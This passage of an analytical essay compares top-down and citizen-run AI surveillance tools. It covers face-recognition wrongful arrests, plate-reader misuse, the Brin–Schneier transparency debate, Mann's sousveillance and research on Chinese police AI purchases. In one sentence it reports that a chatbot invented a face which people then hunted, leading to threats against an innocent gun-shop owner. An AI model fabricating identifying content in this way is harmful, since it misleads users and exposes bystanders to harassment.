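Only people with influence can get a tool switched off. The local governments in Hunan could stop using Zero Trust, while most people on Chicago's list of likely shooters and victims had no way of knowing their scores. American cities have cancelled dozens of plate-reader contracts, so residents can end a programme too, but only by persuading their councils.

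### From a flag to a punishment

The harm from a wrong flag depends heavily on how many people must agree before anyone acts on it. An immigration agent who gets a wrong name can detain the person without consulting anybody. Discipline staff in China checked Zero Trust's alerts before acting, and most of the officials they caught kept their jobs. When Rosie flagged an expense claim, a volunteer and then the Chamber of Deputies had to agree there was a problem before anyone repaid anything.

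People who review a face match are seldom independent, because they all look at the same match. Three reviewers in a row who each catch half of all wrong flags would therefore probably let through more than the one in eight expected if they were independent. Written rules may not help either. According to the complaint in the Kentucky lawsuit over a wrongful arrest for check fraud, the department's policy treated face recognition only as a source of leads, ID Tech reported. If so, the detective ignored that safeguard.

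Bottom-up tools usually need more people to agree before anyone is punished, since the citizens who run them can't fine or arrest anyone. They lose this advantage when publication is itself the punishment, as with the posts that named the gun-shop owner, which nobody had to approve.

### Who holds the data

Governments can compel people to supply data. Nobody can get a passport without a photograph or legally drive on public roads without a number plate. But citizens who examine officials have to rely on what officials publish, what a records law forces them to release, or what somebody leaks. Aizupiete and Jekabsone identified poor access to open data as the main weakness of bottom-up tools. Governments also have more money. An opinion piece for WBUR (2026) contrasted protesters' phone cameras with ICE's budget of nearly $85 billion.

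Powerful people can also cut off the data used to watch them. In the early 2020s, hobbyists used public records to follow the private jets of Elon Musk, Taylor Swift and other celebrities. The celebrities protested, and in April 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration changed its rules to hide such flight data from the public, according to Cosmic Log's *How watching the watchers could help stop Big Brother* (2025). Drivers have no similar way to hide their journeys from plate cameras.

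Misuse by citizens' groups can be harder to detect than misuse by governments because public records laws don't cover volunteers. The EFF could expose improper license plate searches because police departments keep logs that outsiders can request under those laws. If someone at ICE List used the leaked files on 41,000 people to find a former partner, no outsider could demand a log that would show it.

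### Who can see a mistake and who answers for it

Deputies whom Rosie flagged could see the accusation and the receipt, and could reply in public. Officials whom MARA scored had no written score to contest, because staff kept the scores out of reports. Government employees may therefore not learn of an error, but they usually have a known employer, a personnel file and sometimes a union. A stranger whose face an agent scans on the street has none of these.

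Large organisations also make it hard to find the person responsible. The engineer Steve Mann and his students saw this in 2001, when they took cameras into shops that filmed their customers. *Sousveillance* (Mann, Nolan and Wellman, 2003) reports that some managers pretended to be sales clerks and said only the manager could allow photography. Managers said head office had ordered the shop's cameras, and head offices said insurers required them.

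Someone whom Mobile Fortify misidentifies would face a similar chain, in which the agent relied on the app, ICE relied on CBP's system, and CBP relied on a company's software. Still, each of these parties can be located and served with a lawsuit, while an online crowd may have no such chain and no one who can be found to sue.

### One wrong face in three directions

The Tennessee woman's case shows how much harm a wrong match by police can do. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, were investigating bank fraud and obtained a warrant after face-recognition software picked her out as a possible suspect. In July 2025 US marshals arrested her at gunpoint while she was babysitting four young children, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). She was held as a fugitive in a Tennessee jail for almost four months and spent nearly six months in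 custody in total.

By then, a detective, a court and a team of marshals had all been involved, apparently without anyone checking where she had been. Her bank transactions showed that she was in Tennessee. She said, as A&E reported, that a five-minute conversation with a detective was enough to free her.

Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026) noted that police took eight months after the arrest to admit what had gone wrong. The interim chief told A&E that the initial investigation "could have been more complete". The department has adopted a formal policy on face recognition.

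The harm from a wrongful arrest can continue after release. A North Carolina man spent three months in jail after a false facial recognition match in Jacksonville, Florida, and lost his job, his home and custody of his children, according to ACLU of Florida's *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest*. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* lists cases up to August 2025, though supporters of the technology called one such arrest an isolated mistake when the ACLU sued Detroit's police over it in 2021.

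Suing doesn't always work. Michigan Public's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* (2025) reports that a judge dismissed a case by a woman who was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her over a carjacking. Face recognition was only part of the reason for that charge, whereas the Kentucky judge objected to an arrest based only on an AI match.

This distinction makes sense only if the other evidence is independent. Police often show a matched photograph to a witness, but the software chose that face because it resembles the suspect, so if the match is wrong, an honest witness may easily make the same mistake.

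No published case shows a government wrongly matching one of its own officials. Suppose a city runs face recognition on video from outside a contractor's office, and the software wrongly names a planning official as a late-night visitor. The city could use his calendar and door-badge records to clear him in an afternoon, and he would probably keep his salary in the meantime. But if the match only raised a secret risk score, he might lose a promotion and never learn why. Where inspectors can detain officials, as they can in China, he could end up in a position much like the Tennessee woman's.

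In the Minneapolis case, citizens trying to identify a federal agent searched for a face that a chatbot had invented. The gun-shop owner faced threats and lost his Facebook account, but he kept his freedom, and fact-checkers cleared him within a day because both the accusation and the evidence against it were public. However, he had nobody obvious to sue, and no one can make a crowd adopt a formal policy. Brumfiel reported that the Minnesota Star Tribune, whose publisher had the same name as the gun-shop owner, suspected a coordinated disinformation campaign, so it was unclear whether all the accusers were sincere.

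The wrong match also meant that people who set out to expose an official ended up hunting a civilian. This is a particular danger of searching the whole internet. A wrong match on the Los Angeles police site would lead to another Los Angeles officer, whose department could check who was on duty. Bottom-up face searches are therefore much safer when the collection contains only officials, even if the software makes just as many mistakes.

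### Brin's two cities and Schneier's exponent

Brin (1998) argues in *The Transparent Society* that the threat to freedom is too few people using surveillance technology, not too many. The book's first chapter, *The Challenge of an Open Society*, describes two future cities with cameras on every lamp post and almost no street crime. In one, only the police see the pictures. In the other, any citizen can view any camera, including those inside police headquarters. An officer in the second city arrests a teenage shoplifter with great care because she knows that strangers are watching her work. Brin thinks the cameras will come whatever the law says, so the remaining choice is who may look through them.

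American plate readers resemble the police-only city, except that the search logs give a partial view into headquarters. If the cameras themselves were open to everyone, any jealous ex could do what the Braselton police chief did. Brin saw this problem, and in the same chapter he asks whether convicted criminals should lose access, because they might follow someone home, and whether anybody should be able to search a crowd for a particular face. He also wonders whether people would respond by wearing masks in public, as immigration agents did in 2025.

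Schneier, who objected that a new fact helps the stronger party more, compared a person's existing power to an exponent:

value of information = (amount of information)^power

Suppose, for illustration, that the value of information is the amount someone holds raised to the level of their power. If a citizen has a power of 1 and a police force has a power of 3, doubling what each knows from 2 units to 4 raises the value of the citizen's information from 2 to 4 and the police force's from 8 to 64. Sharing everything could therefore widen the gap between them. Schneier's everyday example of unequal power is a patient who can't sensibly answer a doctor's request to undress with "You first, doc."

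He still wants cameras pointed at police and at offices where lawmakers meet lobbyists, and he thinks police should record every interrogation. He objects to watching everybody without a warrant or a specific reason.

In his reply, *In Defense of a Transparent Society*, Brin accepts that power multiplies the value of information but says that citizens can increase their own power by pooling their influence in campaign groups and setting elites against one another, such as regulators against companies. He also asks who would decide which people are powerful enough to deserve scrutiny, since the powerful would probably write the definition and its exceptions. He challenges his critics to name one time in history when elites let anyone stop them from watching others.

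Several of the cases support his point about dividing elites. The complaint by the Braselton chief's victim made no progress until the sheriff's office passed it to state investigators, and Albania's special prosecutors pursued the agency that built the prime minister's virtual minister. The EFF is the kind of group he has in mind, since no single driver could have collected 12 million search records. But this works only where rival authorities exist and are willing to act against each other, and Zero Trust had no such authority to back it in Hunan.

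His question about definitions is also a good one. ICE List's founder decided that support staff belonged on a public list, and many people would disagree. Some rules are clear, though, such as Brazil's requirement that deputies publish their expenses, which applies to them because they hold office and spend public money.

Brin is only half right to doubt that limits can be placed on what elites see. San Jose's council did shorten the time that police keep license plate records. But a federal agency accessed Illinois's plate data in violation of state law, and outsiders had to discover it. Limits on what officials may see seem to need people who check on the officials, which is Brin's main point.

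### Mann's sousveillance

Mann and colleagues call watching from below "sousveillance", from the French *sous* (below) and *veiller* (to watch). Their best-known example is the bystander's video of Los Angeles police officers beating Rodney King in 1991. A state jury convicted none of the officers, but a federal jury later convicted two. Both juries saw the video, so it did not by itself determine whether the officers would be punished.

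The shop visits were part of a series of five "performances" in a large Canadian city, in which Mann and his students wore cameras and projected the pictures for passers-by. Shop staff objected most in places with the most cameras of their own, such as casinos and jewellery stores. They also objected more when a wearer refused to stop filming than when he said his employer required it.

Staff in the performances resisted a lone critic with a camera but accepted an employee who appeared to be following orders. This suggests that they cared less about the camera than about on whose behalf it was being used. However, the performances were closer to street theatre than to controlled experiments, and the results may not apply elsewhere.

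Mann and colleagues also had a doubt about their own idea. They thought that coveillance, their term for everybody recording everybody, might serve the people who already hold power, because it would make constant monitoring seem normal and leave far more data to collect. ICE's searches for faces and the activists' searches for agents both draw on pictures that people posted of themselves, which supports their concern.

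### What Chinese police did after unrest

China is close to Brin's police-only city, and economists have tried to measure what its police gained from the cameras. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) collected 9,267 reports of protests, public demands and political threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that software compiles from the world's news. Among almost three million government contracts, they found 28,023 in which police and other security bodies bought from makers of face-recognition software. One contract, with a police department in Heilongjiang province, required a system covering at least 30 million people.

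When a prefecture, the administrative level below a province, had one standard deviation more unrest, its security agencies signed about 0.2 standard deviations more face-recognition contracts in the next quarter. Before the unrest, they had bought only slightly more than usual. They also bought more high-resolution cameras afterward. A year after buying AI, they hired fewer new police officers, with a larger share of them in desk jobs.

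It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked. Because restless places buy more face recognition, a simple comparison could make it look as if the software caused unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which police can't control. Some weather makes unrest more likely, particularly on days when there is already unrest elsewhere in the country. A program chose the most useful combinations of 18 weather measurements, with thunder among the strongest, and predicted how much unrest each place should have had. The researchers then looked at whether the same weather led to less unrest where police already had more face recognition:

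effect of weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × police stock of face recognition

The stock is measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect is 0.92 at an average stock and 0.69 at one standard deviation higher, a quarter less. Where police had built up both face recognition and cameras, the effect fell by half or more. Cameras alone didn't reduce it. AI bought by public bodies such as schools and hospitals made no clear difference either, which counts against the idea that well-run or modern places simply have less unrest.

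The estimate is imprecise, and the data fit anything from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. Only about a quarter of the events were protests. The count also depends on news reports, so police who became better at suppressing news would seem to have prevented unrest. Beraja and colleagues partly answer this objection by finding similar results for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably don't treat alike. They don't claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

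More recent evidence also gives reason not to exaggerate the effect. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, point out that recorded dissent in China has kept rising as surveillance has spread. The protests against lockdowns in 2022 grew for months despite heavy online censorship. This is compatible with face recognition reducing protest, because protest can rise and still be lower than it would otherwise have been.

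All of this could happen without any officer breaking a rule. Police bought a lawful product, and residents probably found it harder to protest. The kind of audit that caught people using plate readers to stalk others in Georgia would have found nothing wrong.

China's AI surveillance technology has also spread abroad. Beraja and colleagues report that companies that won a police contract after unrest became about three times as likely to begin exporting. *Chinese Surveillance and AI* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a description of China as the world's largest exporter of this technology. Carrozza and colleagues worry most about partly democratic buyers, because they can now purchase a system that took China decades to build.

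### Are bottom-up tools safer?

Köbis and colleagues saw more reason for optimism about bottom-up tools. The worst documented harms, including six months in jail, came from top-down tools, which supports their view, and no civic group has anything close to 120,000 cameras. But several cases show that a bottom-up tool can hurt people with very little power.

The leaked plate-search logs are probably the most serious case, because data that helped victims of police stalking could also have helped men find other women who were hiding from them.

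A tool aimed at powerful people may also flag the people they use. Laranjômetro, the Brazilian program that looked for sham candidates, was meant to expose parties but produced a list of women. Accusing a woman exploited by a party might well harm her more than the party.

Citizens also sometimes use the state against one another. In the Texas abortion case, according to the Institute for Justice, an abusive partner prompted the police search, so he did not need his own access to Flock. A harsh law or a willing officer can let any citizen use a top-down tool against another.

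Even well-meant schemes can reproduce local hierarchies, as Olken's comment forms seem to have done in Java when neighbourhood heads handed them out.

On a panel in August 2025, Brin proposed that people rent pseudonyms carrying a credibility score, possibly through a bank, Cosmic Log reported. Someone who spread false accusations would lose credibility but keep their anonymity. This might have slowed the Minneapolis rumour more than extra cameras would have. But it would require a new database of ordinary people's behaviour, and an unpopular but truthful accuser could end up with a bad score.

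### The power to punish

Brin and Schneier agree on more than their exchange suggests. In *DAVID BRIN's transparency page*, Brin asks whether it matters more what government knows about people or what it might do to them. Schneier's exponent is also about what people can do with information. Both point to the power to punish as the deciding factor, and the direction of watching is a rough guide to who has that power.

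The cases fit this view better than they fit a simple split between top-down and bottom-up scrutiny. Rosie and the false naming in Minneapolis both came from citizens watching officials, but Rosie's targets could answer, while the falsely named gun-shop owner faced threats from strangers. Chicago's scores for residents and for police officers both came from the city's side, but residents risked harsher charges, while the researchers who scored the officers proposed training for them.

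Punishment here includes more than arrest and dismissal. A crowd with no legal authority can drive away someone's customers, get their online account closed or keep them from sleeping at home. The power to punish doesn't by itself make misuse likely. A court can imprison people, but it has to hear the accused first and give reasons, and another court can reverse its decision. The danger arises when a person or crowd can punish someone based on an AI system's flag and the target can't get anyone to review it.

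The direction of scrutiny is still a useful first guess at the risk of misuse, because governments can usually do far more to people than volunteers can. But it is a poor guide to future risk, because the tools remain when the power to punish changes hands. Carrozza and colleagues note that a face-recognition network linked to national identity records is hard to remove even after the government that bought it has gone. Citizens' lists can last just as long. Volunteers built ICE List to hold officials to account, but a future government hostile to ICE could use it to decide whom to dismiss, which would make it a top-down tool.
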